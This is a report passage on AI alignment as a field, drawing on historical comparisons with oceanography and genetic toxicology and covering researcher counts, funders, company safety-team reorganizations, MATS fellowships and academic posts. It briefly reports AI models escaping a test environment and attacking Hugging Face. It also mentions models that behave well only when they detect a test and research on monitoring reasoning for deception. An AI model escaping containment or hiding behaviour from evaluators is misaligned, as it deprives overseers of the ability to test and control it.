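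In 1969, Congress barred the military from funding research without a direct relationship to a military function, which left the Navy less free to pay for general research. The National Science Foundation, which was already supporting oceanographers, expanded its ocean programs in the 1970s and became the leading federal funder of oceanography at universities. Congress had also begun paying for marine research through state universities, and in 1970 the government created the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a civilian agency that needed oceanographers for fisheries and weather forecasting. The Navy continued to fund research, but it was no longer the field's only large source of support.

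The end of the Cold War weakened the military case again. Oreskes describes how Munk and others turned to climate change, where they found a new use for methods that the Navy had paid them to develop. They proposed to send low-pitched sounds across the Pacific and time their arrival. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so travel times that shortened over the years would show that the ocean was warming. Conservationists objected that the noise might harm whales, and the project shrank.

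Oceanography is the hardest of the three cases to reconcile with Abbott's argument. Universities such as Washington, Texas A&M and Oregon State have departments or schools of oceanography, but most universities have none, and undergraduate majors are uncommon. Students typically study physics, chemistry, biology or geology before becoming oceanographers in graduate school. Oceanographers have nonetheless trained their own successors since before the war, and many of those successors have found jobs as oceanographers.

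Oceanography's few departments seem to hire each other's graduates in the usual way, which a defender of Abbott could cite in his support. If so, a field can survive with a few dozen departments and very few majors when outside money is steady enough. Ships probably help too, because a physicist and a biologist who both need a research vessel for a month have a practical reason to stay in the same institution.

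### Genetic toxicology

Genetic toxicologists study whether chemicals damage DNA. Scott Frickel's *Chemical Consequences* (2004) traces the field to geneticists who studied radiation, many of them at the Atomic Energy Commission's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Some of these geneticists began to worry that pesticides, drugs and food additives might also cause mutations that people would pass on to their children.

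In 1969 Alexander Hollaender, who had built up the biology division at Oak Ridge, led the founding of the Environmental Mutagen Society. Frickel describes the campaign as a movement of established scientists who wanted to study the danger of environmental mutagens and get governments to act on it. They recruited across disciplines and made little effort to set up departments.

The work spread easily because it had a cheap test. The biochemist Bruce Ames's test uses *Salmonella* bacteria that cannot make histidine, a nutrient they need to grow. A technician spreads them on a plate with almost no histidine and adds a chemical, often with liver extract to imitate how the body would change it. Most of the bacteria stop growing, but a few mutate and regain the ability to make histidine, and each of these grows into a visible colony. If the plate has many more colonies than one without the chemical,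 the chemical probably causes mutations.

Meanwhile, Congress passed a law in 1974 abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission, the field's first patron, and the commission closed in January 1975. Frederick de Serres and Heinrich Malling, two of the Oak Ridge geneticists, had already moved to the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences in 1972. The Food and Drug Administration and the new Environmental Protection Agency also needed people who could judge whether a chemical was dangerous. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the government require tests for mutations, among other effects, so chemical companies needed such people too.

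The later history of genetic toxicity testing is good evidence for the value of a legal requirement. Interest had shifted from inherited mutations to cancer, partly because Ames and colleagues reported in 1975 that 156 of 174 known carcinogens, or 90 percent, caused mutations in the bacterial test. In a federal study of 73 chemicals published in 1987, each of four quick genetic tests agreed with long-term cancer studies in rodents only about 60 percent of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second also counts chemicals that don't cause cancer, but the tests clearly predicted cancer less well than many people had hoped. Regulators kept requiring them anyway, and a company that wants approval for a new drug today normally has to submit a set of genetic toxicity tests, including the bacterial one.

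Universities have since created few positions under the name genetic toxicology. Genetic toxicologists who become professors usually work in departments of toxicology, environmental health or genetics. The US civil service has job categories for toxicologists and for geneticists, but none for genetic toxicologists. The field is interstitial, as this report uses the term, and has lasted in that state for over half a century.

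### Conditions for lasting without departments

Having several employers seems to have mattered in all three fields. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each employer has a 30 percent chance of abandoning a field in any decade and never returns. A field with one employer then has about a 34 percent chance of still having its support after thirty years (0.7³). With three employers that decide independently, the chance that at least one remains is about 72 percent. If the three always act together, the chance falls back to 34 percent, so a field's security depends on how independent its employers are as well as how many it has. Several AI companies that depend on the same investors, for example, may be closer to one employer than to several.

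The employers also need a reason to keep paying when the subject is out of fashion. Genetic toxicology has the clearest one, because the law requires companies to submit the tests. The Navy had a continuing operational need to find submarines. No law required operations research, and its support depended on companies continuing to save money with its methods. But a legal requirement creates demand for the test named in the rules, and a laboratory can meet that demand for decades with technicians and no new research.

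A shared qualification is the third plausible condition, and the evidence for it is the weakest. Oceanography has a recognizable PhD. Operations research has degrees too, but employers readily accept mathematicians and engineers. Genetic toxicology never had a common degree and relied instead on standard tests, which let regulators compare results from different laboratories regardless of where their staff had studied. Perhaps a field needs some agreed way to recognize competent work, such as a degree or a standard test.

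Librarians have thousands of independent employers, steady demand and a common master's degree, yet universities closed many library schools. Outside employment can evidently keep an occupation going without protecting the departments that do research for it.

Three cases are too few to establish three conditions, especially when all three fields survived. A proper test would include fields that disappeared after losing their patron, but these are harder to find because surviving fields have societies that preserve their records and sometimes pay for their histories, as Britain's Operational Research Society did when it funded a book by Kirby. The three fields were also lucky that other agencies or companies were spending more on research when each lost some of its original support. A field that lost its patron while research spending was falling generally might not have found another.

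All of these fields also depended on universities, because the people whom outside employers paid had first trained in disciplines with departments of their own. Physicists and mathematicians staffed the first operations research groups, the founders of genetic toxicology had trained as geneticists and biologists, and physics and biology departments still supply many of oceanography's students.

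## Where alignment researchers work and who pays them

Alignment researchers, like oceanographers and genetic toxicologists, work for several kinds of employer. Estimates of how many work for each kind differ widely, mainly because people disagree about which jobs count as alignment research.

### Counting the researchers

The most detailed public count, from September 2025, includes about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 490 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The 2022 figures were 300 and 100. Nobody seems to have published an equally detailed count in 2026.

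The person who made the count used an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated the number of staff at each from its website. Most employees at a company like Google DeepMind don't do technical safety research, so the estimates for such companies came from their research agendas and publications instead, and include only teams that do this research full-time.

The table groups the technical organizations by type of employer. It leaves out three that had closed and one duplicate entry. A few organizations could go in more than one row.

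| Employer | People | Share | Largest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 264 | 43% | Apart Research (40), METR (31) |
| University groups | 136 | 22% | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) |
| Developers of leading AI models | 90 | 15% | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) |
| Other companies | 73 | 12% | Goodfire (29) |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute (50) |

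These figures cover AI safety, so the number for alignment alone must be lower. Nearly 50 of the people counted work for training programs and shared offices, and about 20 work for organizations that specialize in AI security. But the count also misses many people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it has 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the count. The same researcher pointed out that the count omits many Chinese institutes, as well as professors who work on safety but don't describe their work that way.

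The figures for the AI companies are the least certain. Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their workforce, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

The 2025 count has 85 people at the same four companies, and 15 at OpenAI. Six months of hiring can't explain a difference that large, so most of it must come from different definitions. Olson's column did not define a safety job, and a company could reasonably include the people who write its usage policies or deal with abusive customers, few of whom do alignment research.

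With Olson's figure in place of the 2025 one, developers of leading models would employ 42 percent of the field instead of 15, well above the share at nonprofits. So it is unclear which type of employer is the largest.

The 2025 count is probably more reliable on the size of the other organizations. More than half of them (38 of 66) have five people or fewer, much like the sociology departments of 1936. But those departments belonged to several hundred colleges that wanted much the same kind of sociologist. A five-person nonprofit that studies the mathematics of neural networks and one that tests chatbots for deception may have no job candidates in common. About four in five of the organizations were founded in 2021 or later, so few of them have had to replace a founder or survive the loss of a major funder.

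### How positions begin and end

| Employer | How long a position lasts | Freedom to publish | Access to models | Who chooses the topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Until the company changes its plans | The company can delay or withhold results | Unreleased models, their internal workings and user data | Executives and team leaders |
| Nonprofit | Usually as long as its grants | High, apart from confidential work with companies | Public models, and others if a company agrees | The director and the funders |
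| Government institute | A fixed term or a civil service career | Moderate, since some findings are sensitive | Some unreleased models, if a company agrees | Ministers and the institute's managers |
| University | Decades for a tenured professor, a few years for most others | High | Mostly public models | The professor, within what grants will pay for |

A company creates a position when an executive approves the budget for it. If a team that tests models for deception needs two more people and the head of research agrees, it can hire them within weeks, whatever their degrees are in. A sociology department might need a year to hire two people. But it can expect to fill those positions again in thirty years, while the company may give the money to another team next spring.

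Nonprofit positions usually begin with a grant proposal. A researcher asks a foundation to pay a few salaries for a year or two, and later asks it to renew the grant. The staff can study things that no company would pay for, as long as the foundation is interested. If the foundation changes its mind, it can let the grant run out without having to dismiss anyone.

Positions in a government institute depend on budgets and on what ministers want. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation four months later. Both institutes were less than two years old when they were renamed, and both kept operating.

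The university positions are less secure than they look, because only a few of the 136 people in the table can be tenured professors. Most entries are one professor's research group, made up mostly of doctoral students and temporary researchers, and the group usually ends when the professor leaves. Sam Bowman started an alignment research group at New York University in 2022, and the 2025 count lists it as having closed in 2024. Bowman now works at Anthropic.

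The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shows what can happen to a center that doesn't control its own hiring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it was one of the first places to employ people to study the risks of advanced AI. It belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Interest in its subject had never been greater when the institute closed in April 2024, and a shortage of donors was evidently not the cause.

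Pay varies widely between employers. In 2025, Anthropic advertised alignment research jobs at salaries of more than $300,000, excluding stock. The UK AI Security Institute offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. Few universities can match company salaries, so a computer science department that wants an alignment researcher has to offer other attractions, such as tenure and the freedom to choose a topic.

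Publishing is easier in alignment than in most fields, which reduces one of the university's advantages. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected large samples of papers on AI ethics and AI safety. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences, 1,775 papers in total. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, so they extended an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Much of the latest safety research appears as preprints and blog posts.

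A company researcher can reach the whole field by posting a paper on the company's website, without waiting for peer review, but only if the company allows it. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal reviews and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Outsiders can't tell how many alignment results companies have withheld.

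### Who pays

Companies pay for their own teams out of revenue and investors' money and don't publish what they spend on alignment. Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-compiled reference site, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million.

The estimate is unconfirmed but plausible. If an employee costs $150,000 to $200,000 a year, including office space and computing, $120 million pays for 600 to 800 people. The 2025 count includes nearly 800 people at nonprofits and universities, counting non-technical staff. Some of them cost donors nothing, because universities pay professors to teach.

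Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, provides much of the money. Most of its funds come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, roughly a third of what Longterm Wiki estimates all philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024.

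The field has already lost one large funder. The FTX Future Fund, whose money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants in early 2022, including to several AI safety groups. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it probably could not honor many of its grants. Other foundations rescued some of the recipients, and the number of safety organizations kept growing. That is mildly encouraging, although the rescue depended on other donors having money to spare.

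Companies and governments also fund researchers they don't employ. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for alignment research at universities, nonprofits and elsewhere. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

Having several funders does little to protect a field if they all leave together, as the earlier example of a field with three employers showed. Alignment's funders are financially connected. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports many safety nonprofits. If AI companies lost much of their value, they might cut research while some of the largest donors had less to give. Government money is more independent, but it supports a small share of the field.

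### Safety teams that companies closed or reorganized

OpenAI has repeatedly and publicly reorganized its safety teams. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* dates the end of the team to May 2024. Its two leaders had just resigned, and OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

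OpenAI created its mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, so the team had less to do with alignment than its name suggests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganization.

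Two larger changes followed in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, whose work as head of safety systems had included alignment, was leaving. By Stan's count, OpenAI had now put its safety organization under a research leader twice in less than two years.

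The second change is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which judged whether new models could cause a catastrophe. A few weeks earlier, the company's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on that report, said the company disbanded the team to streamline before selling shares to the public. OpenAI then denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

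The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ on whether the people who do this work still form a team.

A safety researcher who moves into a product team is in much the same position as a professor in a merged department. The researcher can continue their work for a while, but when they leave, a manager with other priorities decides what their replacement will do.

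Other companies have done similar things. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, and Meta split up its Responsible AI team that November, moving most members to its generative AI division. Neither team worked mainly on alignment. OpenAI may look less stable than its rivals partly because journalists follow it so closely.

These company teams are more like professors' research groups, which also come and go, than like academic departments, most of which last for decades. When a research group ends, the department above it keeps the position in the discipline. A company has no equivalent level. The alignment team is usually part of a research division, which is free to hire someone to make models faster instead.

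Researchers have some protection because they can change employers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Thinking Machines, a startup, six months later. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor at OpenAI, also joined Thinking Machines. Leike took a similar job at Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

Alignment researchers can leave a bad employer for a better one without changing fields, much as sociology professors can move between departments. But a sociologist has about a thousand American institutions to choose from, while an alignment researcher who needs access to the most advanced models has perhaps half a dozen companies.

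Researchers who are hard to replace can also put pressure on the company they work for. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading revolts inside OpenAI and Anthropic. But this influence depends on a shortage of talent, whereas tenure protects professors even when hundreds of people want their jobs.

### Why so much of the work is in companies

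AI companies have the money, models and usage data that alignment researchers need. For example, the best way to test whether a new training method makes models more honest is to train two versions of an advanced model, one with the method and one without, and compare them. Few universities could afford to do this even once. Other projects require access to a model's internal calculations or records of how millions of people use it, and companies rarely share either for their best models.

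In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue more broadly that modern AI's need for data, computing power and skilled people has moved the frontier of the field from universities to private companies. Their opening example is the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two scientists at Google DeepMind. As companies become more secretive about the leading models, universities find it harder to examine them or to repeat the companies' experiments.

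Chesterman and Loy conclude that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier. Universities could instead judge the quality of research, check whether results hold up, and act as a counterweight to private interests. For alignment, this would mean that companies develop the methods and academics test them. But a good test often needs the same access as the original research, so the companies would have to cooperate with the academics checking their work.

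The argument is strong for some kinds of alignment research and weak for others. A mathematician who studies what it means for an agent to have a goal needs very little computing power. Several companies also let anyone download certain models, so academics can study their internals. These models are usually less capable than the best private ones. A researcher can use them to develop a technique, such as a way of detecting lies, but won't know whether it works on the most advanced systems until someone inside a company tries it.

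Some academics work for both a university and a company. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, holds positions at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. Such arrangements let university researchers see what companies are doing, and may also benefit students. But they make it harder for a department to know whether a researcher can criticize the industry independently.

Abbott's mechanism is weaker in these conditions. A university department normally offers its graduates the best place to continue their research, so they accept its rules about degrees and topics. If the best place to study alignment is a company, a talented student has less reason to care what a university hiring committee thinks.

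### How employers influence topics

An employer can influence research by hiring people who study one topic rather than another, without dictating their conclusions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of influence in 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. About one in eight, or 1,178, dealt with safety and reliability.

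The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while their interest in problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues attribute this shift to commercial pressures and to concern that AI could threaten human existence. Strauss's post *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) adds that fewer than one in twenty corporate papers examine what happens after release, while lawsuits in these areas are increasing.

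Alignment is one of the research topics that companies favor, probably in part because customers want models that follow instructions, so a method that improves alignment often improves the product too. Companies should therefore be fairly reliable funders of research that makes today's models behave well. They have less reason to pay for work on dangers that customers never notice, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

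A comparison of papers can't show how much of this the employers caused. People who worry about advanced AI may seek jobs at companies because the models are there, and would have studied alignment wherever they worked. Companies may also do plenty of research on how people use their products without publishing it, especially if the results could help someone sue them.

The way researchers divide up the topics suggests that funders have some influence on what gets studied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the main funders of research on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, which is easiest for people who can see all of that reasoning. Foundations and the UK AI Security Institute support much of the work on removing particular abilities from a trained model, which outsiders can try on models they have downloaded. Researchers' access to models may shape their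 choice of topic as much as funders' preferences do.

Interviews are better at showing how the influence works. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to learn why so few researchers in these fields study people. Such studies include experiments on how chatbots affect users.

On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the most serious obstacle to research with people (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3). One interviewee had designed a study that would cost about $300,000 but had to give it up after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a paper based only on computation costs less than $1,000.

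Bo and colleagues also criticize funders for aiming programs mainly at technical work, which can discourage people from writing other proposals. They cite OpenAI's 2023 grants and the British Alignment Project as examples. But one interviewee who reviews grant applications saw funders becoming more open to social research.

Universities impose limits too. One doctoral student had an adviser in computer science who mainly wanted to beat benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the dissertation look like ordinary AI research. Other interviewees had mentors or institutions that saw little value in studying people. Abbott's argument would lead one to expect something like this, since the doctoral student will probably need a job from people who think like the adviser.

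The survey supports this explanation less than the interviews do. Respondents rated the effect on their careers at 0.9 out of 4 and the effect on publication at 1.0, so most did not see professional pressure as a major obstacle. Perhaps people who have adapted to their discipline no longer notice the pressure.

A policy manager at a nonprofit worried that much of the evidence on AI comes from companies that benefit when their models look robust, and that people trust it because those companies employ the best scientists. Others pointed out that companies have the data and talent to do research on a scale that universities can't match. One technical researcher said that people in AI safety are prejudiced against traditional universities, assuming that good research rarely comes from them.

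About 71 percent of the survey's respondents worked in universities, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they reached too few people in industry. They recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, which probably attracted people unusually interested in other disciplines. The survey is therefore better evidence about how academics see the companies than about how company researchers choose their topics.

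## How alignment trains and certifies researchers

In alignment, separate organizations do the things that a university department does for its discipline, and most of them are not universities.

| Function | In an established discipline | In alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Undergraduate major | Short online courses and student groups |
| Teaching | Required courses | Reading lists, a few university courses, work with a mentor |
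| Certifying | PhD | Fellowships, mentors' references, public research |
| Placing graduates | Advisers and the academic job market | Mentors, who often work for the employers |
| Judging work | The discipline's journals and conferences | Machine learning conferences, online forums, companies' internal reviews |

### From a first course to a job

A software engineer with a bachelor's degree who wants to work on alignment usually starts with an online course. The best-known provider is BlueDot, whose courses take 25 to 40 hours and have more than 10,000 alumni. According to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, staff look for promising participants during the course and introduce them to employers and fellowship directors.

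Forty hours of reading and discussion don't teach anyone to do research. Some people go on to a longer technical course. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time one meant for people who can't leave a job or family for months. Others apply directly for a fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises a newcomer's project.

The largest of these is MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, which began in late 2021 and runs for about twelve weeks in Berkeley or London. Fellows now receive $19,200, free housing and up to $24,000 worth of computing. They apply to work with particular mentors, a process that MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares to applying to PhD supervisors. Most mentors work for AI companies, nonprofits or government institutes.

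MATS's *Summer 2026* describes one large group in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start. The fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. Each fellow then meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, writes a research plan and presents a poster at the end. MATS (2026) reports that about three-quarters of fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months. To stay, fellows need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers who don't know their names must approve their work.

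Nina Panickssery's career shows how well the MATS fellowship can turn out. According to MATS, Panickssery went from the fellowship to an award-winning paper and a job at Anthropic, and later became a mentor. Marius Hobbhahn joined the program in the winter of 2022–23 after a PhD in machine learning, and now runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception.

When fellows become mentors, alignment has something like the "production of the producers" that Menand considered a discipline's most important function. But the mentors' employers decide how many new people to hire and can stop lending staff to the program.

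### Who gets in

Getting into MATS is hard. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported spending 22 hours on MATS's forms and tests without getting an offer. For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7 percent) received offers, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis of the program's admissions data. The program had planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors that summer, up from 98 fellows and 57 mentors the previous summer (MATS, *Summer 2025*).

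A language model did much of the early screening. In the experimental research track, which attracted three-quarters of applicants, research skills made up 50 percent of an applicant's score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. The formula multiplied the research score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for experience in an adjacent area and 0.6 for experience in a distant one.

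Suppose two applicants would both get 8 out of 10 for everything, but one has done research only in a distant field. The insider's total is 8, and the outsider's is 6.4 (0.5 × 8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 8). MATS therefore sets an explicit penalty for being an outsider, which faculty hiring committees rarely do. The penalty depends on what people have worked on, though, so someone with a philosophy degree and two good machine learning papers might not incur it.

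Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, said in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that the median age of MATS fellows is 27. The program trains people whom a doctoral program usually would not, since by his figures about 20 percent of fellows have not finished a bachelor's degree and about 15 percent already have a PhD.

However, applicants have become more educated. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share at doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 percent between the program's sixth and ninth cohorts. If that continues, a PhD could become an informal advantage for a fellowship that does not require one.

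The admissions data also allow a rough test of how informative different qualifications are. MATS (2026), the overview of the same analysis, found that a standard coding test predicted admission fairly well but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that nothing on the application, including highest degree, consistently predicted those ratings across three cohorts.

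These results suggest that once an applicant is good enough for a mentor to admit, a degree is a weak predictor of how well they will do over the next three months. They don't show that coding skill or a PhD is useless, because mentors rate only the people they admit, and someone who got in with a poor test score or no degree probably had another strength to make up for it. The samples are also small, with 55 to 67 fellows in each cohort.

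### Where the fellows go

In late 2026, MATS reported that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. Earlier that year, it had reported 80 percent for alumni who finished before 2025. The difference may mean little, because the newest alumni have had less time to find jobs.

Other fellowships report similar results. Constellation says that more than 80 percent of the first cohort of its Astra fellowship work full-time in AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* puts the share at 80 percent among more than 600 alumni of various fellowships, most of them at nonprofits. A fair number had done more than one fellowship, just as young scientists sometimes hold several postdoctoral positions in a row.

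Some people counted as "working in AI safety" have insecure positions. Kidd's figure of 80 percent includes independent researchers who live on grants. In December 2024, MATS followed up on fellows from its spring 2024 extension and found 33 percent doing independent research, 22 percent pursuing a PhD, 17 percent without a job and only 6 percent at technical safety organizations. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and succeeded. The percentages suggest a group of about 18, so a few more job offers would have changed these results substantially. Hiring has picked up since then, and Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year.

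A program's alumni figures don't show what its participants would have done without it. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows this, allowing more than one answer, half said they might have done research on their own that summer, and 41 percent said they might have worked at a technology company. Many of them were clearly on their way into the field already.

MATS could better estimate its effect on careers by comparing applicants on its waiting list with those it admitted. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 applicants; 126 got offers and 63 went on the list. If in three years the people who narrowly missed out are working in alignment nearly as often as those who narrowly got in, the program mainly identifies people who would have succeeded anyway. That would still be useful to employers, and top PhD programs may do much the same.

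The field may soon be training more people than it can employ. Kidd estimated that applications to MATS were growing by 40 to 70 percent a year and the field by about 25 percent. Starting from roughly 1,100 people, the total in the 2025 count, growth of 25 percent would add about 280 jobs in a year. The 2022 and 2025 counts imply annual growth of about 40 percent, which would add 440. MATS now plans three cohorts a year. If each were the size of the summer 2026 cohort, they would produce around 360 fellows a year, not counting those from other programs.

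Employers nonetheless say they struggle to hire. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders for a report on the job market, and found that the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Kidd mentioned one person on Anthropic's alignment team who managed 18 people. An organization short of supervisors wants someone who needs little help, so it may turn away a good beginner even when it can afford another salary.

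### What universities offer

Some universities teach AI safety, usually as an elective in computer science. Stanford has an introductory course, and in fall 2025 the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who also works at OpenAI, taught a graduate course at Harvard. Student groups at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere run reading groups. A computer science student can learn a good deal about alignment this way, but enrollment in the electives counts toward the computer science department. Undergraduate majors in alignment are rare or nonexistent.

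Britain has gone further than the United States with doctoral training centers, which admit students in groups and give them some common training. King's College London and Imperial College London opened one in safe and trusted AI in 2019, and the University of York opened one in safe AI systems in 2024. Both cover more than alignment. At York, for example, students may study how to show that an autonomous vehicle or a medical system is safe enough to use, a problem safety engineers worked on long before chatbots existed. Degrees with AI safety in the name are still too rare for employers to reasonably require one.

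Professors who work on alignment hold positions in various departments:

- Stuart Russell joined Berkeley as a computer scientist in 1986, long before any department could have advertised for an alignment researcher.
- Jacob Steinhardt joined Berkeley's statistics department in 2019.
- Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science in 2021.
- David Krueger moved from the engineering department at Cambridge to the computer science department at the University of Montreal. Krueger's title there is assistant professor in robust, reasoning and responsible AI.

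Krueger's job title comes closest to naming the field, but a successor could hold it without working on alignment, because many kinds of machine learning researchers could call their work robust or responsible. Departments can also list safety as one of several areas of interest in an AI job ad, which lets them hire an alignment researcher without promising to hire another.

The University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Risk Governance Fellow* advertises a one-year position that does name the subject. The position may be renewed for a second year but cannot lead to tenure. The school hopes the fellow will help define a new field of legal scholarship. But the fellowship prepares people to apply for ordinary tenure-track jobs teaching law, and candidates need a law degree or an equivalent such as a related PhD.

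This offer makes sense for a young lawyer because there are few jobs in AI risk governance and more in law schools. It also gives the fellow a strong reason to write articles that law professors will admire. If the fellowship succeeds, Alabama will have trained a law professor who knows a lot about AI risk, but another law school will decide whether that person teaches it or mostly teaches other subjects, such as contracts.

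### Who judges the work

Alignment researchers send many of their papers to general machine learning conferences. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. Using keywords and a language model to find papers on AI safety or ethics, they classed 2,874, just under 3 percent of the total, as purely about safety. The reviewers of an alignment paper are often experts in another part of machine learning. They can tell whether the experiments are sound, but may not know whether the question matters to alignment or whether someone has already answered it in a blog post.

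Many authors also seem not to stay in the field. Of the 20,690 people who wrote the safety and ethics papers, 78 percent wrote only one. Some were surely students or minor contributors, and the study left out preprints, where much alignment research appears. Still, a field with its own departments would have more people whose careers depended on continuing to publish in it.

The authors who do stay belong to two fairly separate groups. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics, whereas pairing the specialists at random would give roughly half. The division may be shallower than this figure suggests, because they classed 51 percent of the authors with two or more papers as mixed.

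The two groups also disagree about evidence. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers tended to see less value in studies of people than researchers from other backgrounds. One interviewee complained that people in the field "have this obsession with a single metric." Sociologists have argued for a century about whether to use quantitative methods or interviews. Sociology departments can require their students to learn both, but nobody can require that of alignment researchers.

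Readers on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum can point out a mistake within hours of publication, much faster than at conferences. Anyone can post on LessWrong, while the Alignment Forum carries only posts by members and posts that members or moderators promote. Readers' votes help others find good posts but may favor well-known authors and popular conclusions. If everyone ignores a post, no editor has to find a qualified critic for it.

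Companies publish alignment research in papers, on their own blogs and in the documents that accompany new models. Colleagues may review it carefully, but outsiders usually don't see the reviews.

Alignment has no long-established journal of its own. The closest thing to a scholarly society is probably the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in 2025 and covers much more than alignment. The association could help the two groups agree on standards, but it has no departments whose hiring decisions would make people follow them.

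### Whether a fellowship can replace a PhD

The strongest argument for fellowships is speed. A doctoral student who finished in 2026 after five years started before the release of ChatGPT, and may have spent much of that time on models that nobody uses anymore. A MATS fellow can apply, do a project and publish a paper in about a year. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 56 of the 73 people who last took part in the seventh cohort or its extension had published at least one paper.

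Newcomers can also do important work in that time. Fellows in an Anthropic program studied what they call subliminal learning. They took a model that preferred owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model also came to prefer owls, but only if both had started from the same base model. A hiring manager can judge a paper like this without caring where its authors went to school.

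Public work especially helps people whom universities would overlook, such as a programmer who never finished college. But someone still has to read it, and most employers rely heavily on people they know. The hiring managers and others whom MATS interviewed generally trusted a colleague's recommendation more than credentials, interviews or publications. Professors' letters counted for little because, as one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant."

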